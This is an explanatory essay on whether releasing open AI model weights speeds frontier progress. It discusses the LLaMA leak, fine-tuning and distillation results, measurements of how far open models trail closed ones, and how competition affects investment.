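# Does releasing AI model weights speed up AI progress worldwide?

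## What the argument claims

When an AI developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download, run and change the model. Some people who worry about very capable AI argue that this speeds up AI progress worldwide. They reason that thousands of outsiders can work on a released model, and that their improvements bring advanced AI sooner than the leading companies would have managed alone. Their usual example is LLaMA, a Meta language model whose weights leaked in March 2023. Many supporters of open release also believe that it speeds progress, but they see this as a benefit. Sceptics doubt that it has much effect on the most capable systems.

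### Terms

Current AI models are neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units. The weights are the numbers that set the strength of those connections. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights using examples until the model performs well. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Someone who obtains the finished weights can run the model without paying that cost, given enough hardware.

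An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, such as Meta's Llama 4 or R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A closed model stays with its developer, and outsiders use it through an app or an API, which lets their own software send requests to the developer's service. "Open-weight" is a weaker term than "open source" because developers who publish weights usually withhold the training data and training code. Llama, for instance, comes with code for running the model but not for training it. Releasing weights is irreversible because nobody can recall the copies others have made.

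Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset, for example to adapt it to a minority language or to legal drafting. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It requires only those outputs, so people can distil closed models as well as open ones.

The frontier is the highest level of capability that any model, open or closed, has reached at a given date. Diffusion, the spread of an existing capability to more users and developers, is different from a rise in the frontier. Timelines are estimates of how long it will take to build AI that matches or exceeds people at most work, and anything that makes such AI arrive sooner "shortens" them. A release could give a hundred million people a powerful tool without changing timelines.

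### The argument in steps

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs as follows.

1. Releasing a model's weights lets many more people experiment with it than otherwise could.
2. Some of those experiments yield better models, or better methods for building and using models.
3. The improvements reach the leading developers, or turn some outsiders into leading developers.
4. Therefore the frontier rises sooner than it would have without the release.

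Premise 1 compares released weights with a closed model, which also permits a good deal of experiment. A programmer can use an API to connect a closed model to a search engine or have it work through a task in stages. Released weights also give people access to the model's internals. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists fine-tuning, pruning (removing parts of the network) and quantization (storing the weights less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper machines) as ways to use this access. Some closed developers offer fine-tuning too, but with more restrictions and at higher cost. The argument should therefore count only experiments that people could not have done through an API.

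Premise 2 is easy to accept in some form, though "better" is vague. A model that becomes cheaper to run, or more fluent in a neglected language, is better for its users but may be no closer to the frontier.

Premise 3 is the hardest to establish. An outside method matters at the frontier only if the leading developers don't already have it, it still works on models much larger than the one its inventors used, and the developers adopt it. Even then, the conclusion depends on what would have happened without the release. If a leading company would have found the same method by itself two months later, the release saved at most two months on that one method. Release could also speed up or slow down frontier progress by changing how much companies compete and invest, even if no outsider improves anything.

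### Three claims under one word

Writers on open weights often use "innovation" or "progress" for three separate effects. In July 2026, thirty-two technology companies and industry organisations issued a joint statement supporting open-weight models. They argued that competition from such models could encourage innovation and that a broader community could improve systems over time (Xinhua, *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models*, 2026). Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that open models accelerate innovation (Combs, *Nvidia, Microsoft and IBM among companies endorsing open-weight AI models*, 2026). Someone could agree with these claims while believing only that releasing weights gives more people access to what already exists.

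Releasing a model's weights spreads existing capability almost by definition. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) lists open-sourcing and theft among the ways state-of-the-art capabilities proliferate soon after someone develops them. Evidence of this spread comes from simple measures, either counts of downloads and users or the time between a capability's first appearance and its general availability.

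*PRISM* (2024) makes the stronger claim that release improves the best open models. It suggests that open models may be advancing faster than closed ones thanks to "a global community of researchers and developers". The paper compares scores for nearly 100 models released over about a year. Its regression shows open models gaining faster, but that is the only reported term not marked as statistically significant. The comparison also cannot separate the community's work from that of the companies behind the models. If Meta spends more on its next Llama and the new model scores higher, open models have improved without any help from outsiders. A better study would take one released model and measure how outsiders' versions of it perform on tests they had not trained for, excluding the original developer's later releases.

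Releasing weights shortens timelines only if it raises the frontier, and showing that it does requires further evidence. That evidence would have to be either a method that people first worked out on open weights and that leading developers then used to build a stronger model than they otherwise could have by that date, or a new developer that reached the frontier by starting from someone else's weights. Closed developers publish little about their training, so it is hard for outsiders to see when they adopt such a method.

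A narrow gap between open and closed models doesn't show that open models speed up the leading developers. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes open and closed models as "advancing in a tight loop", but its examples are mostly of open models catching up. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic released much stronger closed models in 2025, and DeepSeek then came close to them again by updating R1. This shows that DeepSeek could keep up, but not whether it made OpenAI and Anthropic move faster.

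In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) separated integration progress (new applications), safety progress and capability progress (advances at the frontier), and concluded that open release helps integration most. They expected frontier advances to come almost exclusively from leading companies, because few others have the computing power, data and staff. They put the computing cost of training a new foundation model at $10 million to $100 million at the time and cited projections of $1 billion to $10 billion. This makes it hard for outsiders to become frontier developers, but the other branch of premise 3 could still hold because, as they also noted, experts inside the leading companies can draw on open work, and those companies may later hire people who learned their skills using open models. They based their argument on resources and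 did not estimate how much the open work contributes.

### Bostrom on openness and speed

The argument is older than open-weight language models. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, a 2016 technical report by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, asks whether openness leads to faster AI development and whether faster development is desirable. Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, knew of no earlier academic work that directly addressed the long-term effects of openness. He published a journal version under the same title in 2017.

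Bostrom thought the short-term case, which is about diffusion, was fairly simple. Software and knowledge of algorithms are non-rival goods, meaning one person's use of them leaves no less for anyone else. Making them free lets more people use them at little extra cost, so current techniques spread faster. Bostrom expected this effect to be positive but small, because AI researchers already published so much.

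Bostrom distinguished two situations over a period long enough for new research. In the first, a general rule, such as a change in patent law or a strong professional norm, pushes all developers towards openness. The effect on speed is then ambiguous, because the rule may also weaken everyone's incentive to invest. In the second, a single developer chooses to be more open than is in its commercial interest. The rest of the industry keeps its incentives and gains the shared knowledge, so this case is "more favourable to the hypothesis that openness speeds progress". Bostrom's best guess was that such unilateral choices do speed up progress, especially where the research is theoretical or concerns methods of production. He was less confident about products that compete directly with commercial ones.

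Bostrom thought that somewhat more openness would change the pace of AI research only modestly, so he gave more attention to how openness tightens the race between developers, which could make it harder for a leader to pause. He based his expectation about speed on considered judgement rather than measurement.

It is uncertain how far Bostrom's argument applies to weights, because his paper defines openness as putting source code into the public domain and publishing freely about algorithms and scientific insights. An algorithm can help its reader build the next system, but weights are the product of one training run and reveal much less about how to carry out a bigger one. Scott Alexander, who was among those who objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open, draws this contrast in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a 2026 essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He writes that the objectors imagined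 AI as algorithms that could leak, so that anyone who had one could become a frontier lab, whereas people who have an open-weights model today "can use it but not improve upon it".

That last phrase is an overstatement, since fine-tuning does improve models for particular purposes. But the contrast and Bostrom's caveat about products both give some reason to expect less acceleration from weights than from ideas. The caveat applies because a strong open-weight model competes with closed models for the same customers. However, training costs have grown enormously since 2016, so a free copy of an expensive model saves outsiders far more than free code did then.

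### Whether faster progress is good or bad

Supporters and critics of open release often share the premise that it speeds up AI progress. Seger and colleagues name faster progress as one of three main benefits of openness, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists "facilitating AI research" and "wider adoption and innovation" among four. People who worry about shorter timelines see the same effect as a drawback. A supporter who credits open models with driving AI forward therefore cannot dismiss that worry, unless they mean only that AI has spread more widely or that open models have improved. Critics who cite download figures as proof of shorter timelines also confuse wider use with faster progress.

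Faster AI progress is not the main objection to open weights. Alexander says most AI safety organisations have stayed neutral on open weights, and the essay's main concerns are hacking and bioterrorism. Seger and colleagues, who were more worried than most about release, said it was "hotly debated" whether faster capability progress is desirable, and would count it as a benefit only where the gains exceeded the added risk.

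Part of the disagreement is about whose interests matter. Bostrom thought faster progress was probably good in the short and medium term, mostly for economic reasons. In the long term, someone who gives priority to people alive today has a strong reason to want advanced AI early, because almost 1% of the population dies each year and such AI might sharply lower the death rate. For someone who gives future generations equal weight, a few years' delay matters little, and the main concern is whether humanity gets through the transition safely. Early arrival might help by preventing other catastrophes, such as nuclear war, but it also leaves less time to work out how to make AI systems do what their designers intend.

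Lost time would matter less if openness sped up safety research equally. As an invented example, suppose that advanced AI is ten years away and that openness makes capability research 10% faster but safety research only 2% faster. The AI would arrive after about 9.1 years, and safety researchers would have done roughly 9.3 years' worth of work at the old pace, instead of ten. Bostrom expected a shortfall of this kind because safety researchers were likely to share their work anyway, so a general increase in openness would give them less that was new. He added in a note that safety work might also be harder to divide among many scattered contributors.

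Bostrom also saw considerations on the other side. Developers can fool themselves about a system's safety more easily than about its abilities, which they can test, so outside criticism may help safety more than abilities. Outsiders may also be more willing than companies to work on safety because everyone benefits from it.

The reply to Bostrom is stronger for weights, because safety researchers outside the companies may publish everything they find and still lack a model to study. Kapoor and colleagues call weights essential for several forms of research in interpretability (the study of how a model works internally), security and safety. They point out that closed developers regularly retire models, which prevents others from repeating an experiment, and that built-in safety filters can make some studies impossible. Capability researchers at the leading companies, by contrast, already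 have strong models to work on. Interpretability researchers want to study the finished model itself, while someone trying to train a stronger one would learn more from the data and code that developers usually withhold.

Seger and colleagues accepted only part of this argument. They wrote that interpretability researchers need nearly full access to a model, but that many evaluations need only its answers, which an API supplies. In 2023 interpretability techniques did not yet work on the largest models, and outside researchers sometimes lacked the computers to run those models. Some abilities appear only in the largest models, however, so researchers need those models to study them. For much of the other work, an open model well behind the frontier may be enough. If so, safety research is a reason to release good models, but not much of a reason to release the best ones.

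## What outside developers add to released models

### The LLaMA leak and what followed

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters (weights). Under the terms in Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), researchers had to apply for access, which the company granted case by case, and the licence ruled out commercial use. A week later, on 3 March, someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Meta filed takedown requests, but people were soon running the model on their own machines. The news item *Runaway LLaMA* reports that a computer scientist got the 13-billion-parameter version working on a MacBook.

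LLaMA could continue a piece of text but often failed to follow instructions. On 13 March, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford released Alpaca, a version of the 7-billion-parameter model that did follow them. In *Alpaca*, they describe taking 175 human-written instructions and answers and having an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, produce 52,000 more in the same style for less than $500. Fine-tuning LLaMA on these took three hours on eight data-centre chips and cost less than $100. Five of the researchers then compared Alpaca's answers with text-davinci-003's without knowing which was which, and preferred Alpaca's 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. The test leaned towards everyday requests such as writing emails, and the team acknowledged that it was limited in scale and diversity.

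Vicuna followed on 30 March, from a team at several universities. They fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA for around $300, using about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on the website ShareGPT. They then had GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, mark both chatbots' answers to 80 questions. Vicuna scored 638 points, 92% of ChatGPT's 693. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) gave this in its headline as "90%* ChatGPT Quality", with the asterisk marking a note that described the evaluation as "fun and non-scientific". The team also warned that GPT-4 was not very good at judging mathematics and coding, which were two of Vicuna's weak points.

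On 4 May Patel and Ahmad (2023) published a leaked memo by a Google researcher under the title *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. The researcher argued that neither company had a lasting advantage over open-source developers, who were doing with $100 and 13 billion parameters what Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. The researcher also made an early version of the claim that outside work reaches the leading developers, pointing out that most open-source work was built on Meta's architecture, so nothing stopped Meta from putting outsiders' improvements straight into its products. The memo was one employee's opinion, and Patel and Ahmad disagreed with it, as did the other researchers they consulted. Its claim that the best open models were "largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT" relied on evaluations like Vicuna's.

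Less of this probably depended on the leak than it might seem. The Alpaca team kept to Meta's research licence and asked the company for guidance before releasing their own weights, so they may well have had approved access. On 28 March, the chip company Cerebras released models it had trained from scratch. Meta offered LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, for general download in July 2023. Unless the leak persuaded Meta to do that, it gave hobbyists a head start of only four or five months.

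### Why it was so cheap

Meta had already done most of the computing behind Vicuna by training LLaMA, the model Vicuna was built on. LMSYS put the training of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA at 135,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one specialised chip running for an hour). Training Vicuna from it took eight chips about a day, or 192 GPU-hours, roughly one seven-hundredth as much.

A technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, then brought fine-tuning within reach of people without data-centre chips. A language model's weights sit mostly in large matrices, which are grids of numbers. A matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16.8 million weights, and ordinary fine-tuning may change every one. LoRA leaves W alone and learns a correction to add to it:

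W + BA

Here B is a matrix with 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product is the same size as W, but training sets only 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% of the number in W. The 8 is the rank, which limits how complicated the correction can be. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses this rank and gives the same formula for the count.

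Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) guessed in *LoRA* that adapting a trained model to a new task needs only a simple correction of this kind. They found that a rank of one or two could be enough for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. The usual training algorithm stores extra numbers for every weight it adjusts, and LoRA adjusts far fewer weights, so it cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. With a rank of four, the file saved for each new task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Training ran only about 25% faster, so the main benefit was that people could fine-tune on smaller machines. Days after Alpaca appeared, a programmer used LoRA to reproduce its training within hours on a single gaming graphics card.

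Hu and colleagues at Microsoft published LoRA, a way to adapt finished models with less computing power, in June 2021. People sometimes cite it as a product of open weights and usually credit the hobbyists around Stable Diffusion, but that image generator's weights didn't come out until 2022. Hobbyists did make LoRA popular, and that may matter, since the Google memo's author complained that the company was making too little use of it. But because LoRA adapts finished models, it is of limited help to a company trying to train a stronger one.

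### What the imitations had learned

Alpaca and Vicuna learned from the outputs of OpenAI's models, and their makers' tests suggested that they had nearly caught up. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) checked this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned three base models, the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and the two smallest LLaMA models, on varying amounts of ChatGPT output, up to 150 million tokens (word fragments). About 70 crowd workers then compared the fine-tuned models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which. The researchers also ran standard tests with known correct answers, covering exam questions, factual questions and programming.

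The crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on the standard tests, the models improved little over plain LLaMA and sometimes got worse. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20 before fine-tuning and 15 after, compared with 31 for ChatGPT.

The imitation models had mostly picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, plain LLaMA also used one 13% of the time, while the most heavily trained imitation model did so 81% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Confident, well-organised answers looked right to raters who lacked the expertise or time to check them. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its ability from its original training, and that the way to improve open models is to build better base models.

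Narrow imitation worked much better. When the researchers trained the same LLaMA on 6,000 ChatGPT-written examples resembling Natural Questions, its score rose from 20 to 27, closing most of the gap. They cautioned that ChatGPT's training data might have included some test questions, which would exaggerate its lead, and that they had tried only simple methods of collecting data and training on it. Still, their result undercuts the usual account of LLaMA, because much of what looked like rapid progress in spring 2023 was a weaker model learning to imitate the style of a stronger, closed one.

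### Reasoning in 2025

By early 2025, similar methods were transferring real skill. When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January, it also released six smaller models built on other companies' weights, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company fine-tuned them on 800,000 examples generated with R1, about 600,000 of which were worked solutions to problems in areas such as mathematics and coding.

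Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on only 1,000 questions, which they selected from 59,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. Gemini, a closed Google model, generated the reasoning for each question. They also used a technique called budget forcing. Whenever the model was about to stop reasoning, their software replaced the stop signal with the word "Wait", which often led the model to check its work and correct a mistake.

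The scores below are percentages from the two papers. AIME is an American school mathematics competition whose 2024 set has 30 problems, and GPQA Diamond is a set of PhD-level science questions.

| Model | How its developers made it | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Closed model without reasoning training | 9.3 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Alibaba's open-weight model | 26.7 | 49.0 |
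| s1-32B | The same Qwen model plus 1,000 examples from Gemini | 56.7 | 59.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B plus 800,000 examples from R1 | 72.6 | 62.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek's own base model plus reasoning training | 79.8 | 71.5 |
| OpenAI o1 | Closed reasoning model | 79.2 | 75.7 |

Training s1-32B took 26 minutes on 16 chips, or about seven GPU-hours. That would cost roughly $14 at the $2 an hour DeepSeek assumes for comparable chips, excluding the data and trial runs. DeepSeek puts R1's reasoning training at $294,000, including $10,000 to create the fine-tuning data but not the cost of the base model. DeepSeek also tried teaching a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason by trial and error, without R1's examples. After more than 10,000 training steps, that model scored 47.0 on AIME, far below the 72.6 of the version trained on R1's examples.

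These results conflict less with Gudibande and colleagues' findings than they seem to. The base models were much stronger than LLaMA, and competition mathematics is a fairly narrow target, the kind on which imitation had worked in 2023. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) presents the s1 result as evidence that the pretrained weights already contained a latent ability to reason, which a thousand examples were enough to bring out. DeepSeek's smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, shows the limits of distillation. It beat GPT-4o on AIME, 28.9 to 9.3, but lost to it on the science questions, 33.8 to 49.9.

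The student models also scored below their teachers. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B trailed R1 on both tests, and s1-32B fell a little short of the 60.0 that Muennighoff and colleagues measured for Gemini on AIME. Muennighoff's team had set out to reproduce something OpenAI had shown with o1 but not explained. Within months, outside developers had made reasoning cheap and widely available, a big change for users, but they did it by following what leading labs had already demonstrated. DeepSeek's researchers expected that going further might still take stronger base models and larger-scale training.

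### What reached the leading developers

Three cases come close to showing outside work travelling in the other direction, from released models to the companies building the strongest ones.

One contribution extended the context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once. LLaMA's was 2,048 tokens. In June 2023 hobbyists found that they could make it several times longer by rescaling the numbers that encode each token's position and then fine-tuning the model a little. They needed LLaMA's weights because the method alters a trained model. A refined version, called YaRN, came out that August, and DeepSeek, a developer near the frontier, later used it to extend the context window of V3, the model underlying R1. But researchers at Meta had independently published the same basic idea in June, so the hobbyists probably saved very little time. Anthropic had also been selling a closed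 model with a 100,000-token window since May 2023, so the method helped DeepSeek catch up in an area where other developers were already ahead.

DeepSeek also tested its training method on another developer's weights. Its researchers first tried their trial-and-error training on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but it failed, and the models tended to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. It began to work on larger models, including a 32-billion-parameter Qwen. They write that success with a model of about 30 billion parameters gave them the confidence to train R1 at full size. Download counts don't measure this kind of contribution. A released model can save a developer time before it commits to an expensive run, though it is hard to say how much. DeepSeek also had its own 230-billion-parameter model, so it could probably have learned the same lesson without Qwen,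 at greater cost.

The clearest example of outside research in a leading model involves no released weights. In a standard language model, attention compares each new token with all the earlier ones, which takes a lot of computation for long texts. Gated DeltaNet, a design from late 2024, instead keeps a fixed-size summary and updates it as the text goes on. The Chinese company Moonshot AI developed a related mechanism and used it in Kimi K3, announced in July 2026. The newsletter Interconnects, in a history of this work, credits academics with much of the progress and notes that K3 ranked third on one index of model capability at its launch. Moonshot reported that K3 turned computing power into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, though this gain also reflects several other changes in design, data and training.

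A new architecture usually requires training a new model from scratch, so Moonshot needed the published research and had little use for existing weights. Alibaba and Nvidia were moving to related designs at around the same time, so someone would probably have scaled up a similar idea before long. But these teams all drew on the same published work and might have been slower without it. This is evidence for Bostrom's original claim about sharing ideas, but only weak evidence for the claim about sharing weights.

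### How much weights reveal

One objection to the whole argument, which underlies Alexander's contrast between algorithms and weights, is that a finished model is little help in training a better one. Weights show the architecture, including the number and size of the layers, but not how the developer chose the data or which experiments failed. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the rewards, training settings and stages that produced the model, along with two approaches the researchers tried and abandoned. A company planning its own reasoning model would learn more from that paper than from R1's weights. Likewise, Google and OpenAI could learn little from LLaMA's weights that they could not have read in Meta's paper.

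In practice, companies often publish weights and papers together. DeepSeek published both, while OpenAI kept o1's weights and methods to itself. If companies that stopped releasing weights also stopped describing their methods, other developers could lose more than the weights.

Another reply is that released weights could speed up progress even if they reveal little about training. Existing models may already be close to what advanced AI requires, and the missing part may be the software that gives them tools and memory and lets them work through long tasks as agents. Released weights let thousands of people try out such software cheaply, and one of them might find a design that works much better. How convincing this is depends on how close one thinks current models are. Most agent software also works through an API, so weights help mainly when an experiment requires direct access to the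 model, as when researchers train it to use a new tool or interrupt it in the middle of its reasoning, as in budget forcing. The leading companies also sell agents, so they are already looking for better designs with stronger models.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to isolate the effect of open releases on later frontier research. The existing evidence mostly traces which releases contributed to later ones. For example, *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that the s1 team's next version replaced the Gemini reasoning with R1's, so one open release contributed directly to another. Such records show that researchers used a model, but without it they would often have used something else, as the s1 team had done with Gemini a few weeks earlier.

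The LLaMA leak looks like a better test because Meta did not choose its date. A researcher could compare work that needed weights with work that needed only an API, before and after the leak on 3 March 2023. But OpenAI opened ChatGPT to programmers on 1 March and released GPT-4 on 14 March. Anyone counting new papers and projects from that spring would have to separate the leak's effect from that of the two launches, which gave outsiders a lot to experiment with without releasing any weights.

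## The gap to the frontier, competition and investment

Open-weight models trail the frontier, so critics often argue that they cannot push it forward. If OpenAI already has a stronger model than any available for download, its researchers have probably tried most of what outsiders discover using the weaker one. Recent evidence gives this argument some support. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, American developers built every model at the frontier from 2023 until at least the end of 2025. Chinese models, which include many of the strongest open ones, trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four.

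### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI measures the lag with its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one number. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on the index, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, the researchers took the highest-scoring open model and looked for the last date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, they repeatedly recalculated the index from randomly resampled benchmark results, and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations.

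That test is generous to open models. When the researchers required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose to six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier. On scores alone, K2.6 was at least five months behind, but the margins of error overlap enough that the two might be level under the more generous test. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the gap at three months and 7 points for January 2023 to October 2025, so open models had not been closing it on this index.

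The lag also depends on the day of measurement, because it grows until someone releases a better open model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used another index and counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the same model was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Lags at release show little trend. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it was released, DeepSeek-R1 130 and Kimi K3 95.

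Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) also expresses the lag in terms of the length of tasks models can handle, measured by how long the tasks take a person. It estimated that open models were 4.4 months behind and that the task length for closed models doubled every 5.5 months. The best closed models could therefore handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long as the best open models could.

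These estimates probably understate the gap. Developers can tune their models to public benchmarks, and Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private ones, whose questions developers have not seen. In mid-2026, open models lagged by roughly 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks, compared with 4 to 6 on public ones. Some of the difference may come from the testing, since evaluators often keep the questions secret by running open models through outside hosting services, which can make the models perform slightly worse. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also suspected tuning in Kimi K3, which he describes in *Import AI 465* as close to the frontier on benchmarks but somewhat brittle.

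The lag in hacking ability seemed to be shrinking. Through most of 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a lag of 6 to 10 months. It later tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. In October 2026, however, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on an index of cyber benchmarks.

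Large jumps by closed models can lengthen the lag again. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend on an earlier version of the cyber index. Later British and American government tests, reported by The Decoder, included 41 tasks that required a model to turn a software flaw into a working attack. The leading American models fully succeeded on 20 of them, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 fully succeeded on none.

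Closed developers also have stronger models that they have not released, so the true gap may be larger than the one measured, as both Epoch AI and Raschka note. The gap to these unreleased models matters most for the objection, because researchers at OpenAI or Anthropic compare an outsider's method with what their own internal models can do.

### Why the lag does not settle the question

The lag compares open models with the frontier as it is. The acceleration argument concerns how far the frontier would have got if nobody had released any weights. A simple calculation shows how little the first reveals about the second:

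lag in months = gap in points ÷ points the frontier gains per month

Suppose the frontier would gain two points a month without open releases, and that open releases make it move 10% faster, at 2.2 points a month. A gap of 8 points is then a lag of 3.6 months instead of four, a difference of about 11 days. Epoch AI's estimate varies by two months depending on the test, and its interval of 7 to 11 points corresponds to a lag of 3.5 to 5.5 months at the slower pace. Nobody could detect an 11-day difference in such data. Yet a frontier moving 10% faster would bring AI that was ten years away nearly a year closer.

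The pace of two points was chosen for convenience. OpenAI took eight and a half months to gain about 8 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Whatever the pace, the lag can't show whether open models speed up the leaders, because open models may follow the frontier at a fixed delay. If they always arrive four months later, the lag stays at four months no matter how much they speed up the leaders.

### Following the frontier by distillation

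Open models might keep up partly through distillation, because their developers can train them on the outputs of each new, stronger closed model. An open model that improves mainly by distillation can follow the frontier but does not advance it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a July 2026 statement that distillation could bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier, but not level with it or ahead. How much distillation contributed to Moonshot's Kimi K3 is disputed. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model on an industrial scale. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) reports his claim and an earlier disclosure by Anthropic that Moonshot and two other Chinese laboratories had used fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with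 its Claude models.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who by then worked at OpenAI, wrote that distillation could not explain away K3's performance. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and used to build open models at the research institute Ai2, thought distillation had contributed at most a small part. Ball's view carries some weight because his employer is among the companies that distillation harms. But he and Lambert were judging from the finished model and Moonshot's published material. The government and Anthropic described access to Claude but did not say how much it had improved K3. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why K3 did so badly at building attacks.

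The answer matters for the acceleration argument. If Moonshot mostly copied, K3 is close to the frontier because of American progress, and its performance is little evidence of what Moonshot could add. If Moonshot did most of the work itself, it is close to becoming a leading developer, and its published methods are more likely to be useful to other leading developers. The truth could also be in between. Lambert points out that catching up takes fewer resources than inventing the next approach, because the leaders have already shown what works. A company can benefit from that knowledge without copying any answers from the leaders' models.

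### Whether open models press the leaders to move faster

A trailing model could still speed up progress at the frontier without containing anything new. If customers can soon get a model that is nearly as good for much less money, a leading company has to offer them a better one. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and the older closed model it was compared with cost $15.17, on tasks that both models solved every time. A company facing such competition might spend more on research, which could raise the frontier. It might also release a finished model sooner, which changes what the public can use but not necessarily what the company can build next.

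Competition also discourages delay. Bostrom gave the example of a developer that needs another six months to make a finished system controllable. If a rival were four months behind, the developer would lose its lead by pausing for six. If it skipped the work, advanced AI would arrive sooner even though no one's research had become faster.

The best-known reaction to an open model came a week after DeepSeek-R1's release in January 2025, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called R1 impressive and promised to "pull up some releases". According to Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better*, he added that the company was mostly excited to continue with its research roadmap. BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* guessed that he meant o3, a reasoning model. OpenAI had unveiled o3 in December 2024, before R1 came out, and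 released it in April 2025. Even if R1 led OpenAI to release o3 sooner, it could not have caused OpenAI to develop it.

Altman was more candid about the competition a few days later, in a question-and-answer session on Reddit. Thurrott's *Sam Altman Discusses DeepSeek and its Impact on OpenAI* quotes him as saying that OpenAI would "maintain less of a lead than we did in previous years". He also said the company had been on the wrong side of history over open source and was discussing whether to release weights, although VentureBeat notes that this was not its highest priority. Industry insiders told Fortune (2025) that DeepSeek was only part of the reason for this change, because business customers also wanted models they could inspect and adapt.

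OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that scored about 141 on Epoch AI's index, on 5 August 2025. Two days later it released GPT-5, a closed model that scored 150. The open release widened access to a model well below OpenAI's best, whether or not DeepSeek influenced the decision.

Similarly, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, Alibaba said that weekend that it would release the weights of Qwen 3.8, a very large model. Alibaba had usually kept its largest models closed. Competition from open models thus has some visible effect on what companies release and when. There is no clear public evidence that it made OpenAI start a training run earlier or finish one faster, but companies rarely disclose those decisions, so such an effect could exist with little public evidence of it.

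### The case that open models slow the frontier

Unlike most people who worry about acceleration, Ball called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", because they deter further capital spending on AI (post of 17 July 2026, reproduced in onusoz, 2026). He was surprised that people who want AI to progress as fast as possible were so enthusiastic about these models, and suspected that they liked how hard the models are to govern. He said many of these people had lobbied him while he was in government for a federally funded data centre costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, where startups could train models at a subsidy and give them away. He thought a world dominated by open models would end up with this kind of state-provided AI, because companies could not profit from it.

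Lambert agreed with Ball about the frontier companies and explained the mechanism in more detail. Strong open models reduce what closed developers can charge. This leaves the developers less profit to put into the next model, and investors provide less money because they expect future profits to be lower too. Lambert expected this to delay the most transformative AI, but not to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the most valuable companies in the world.

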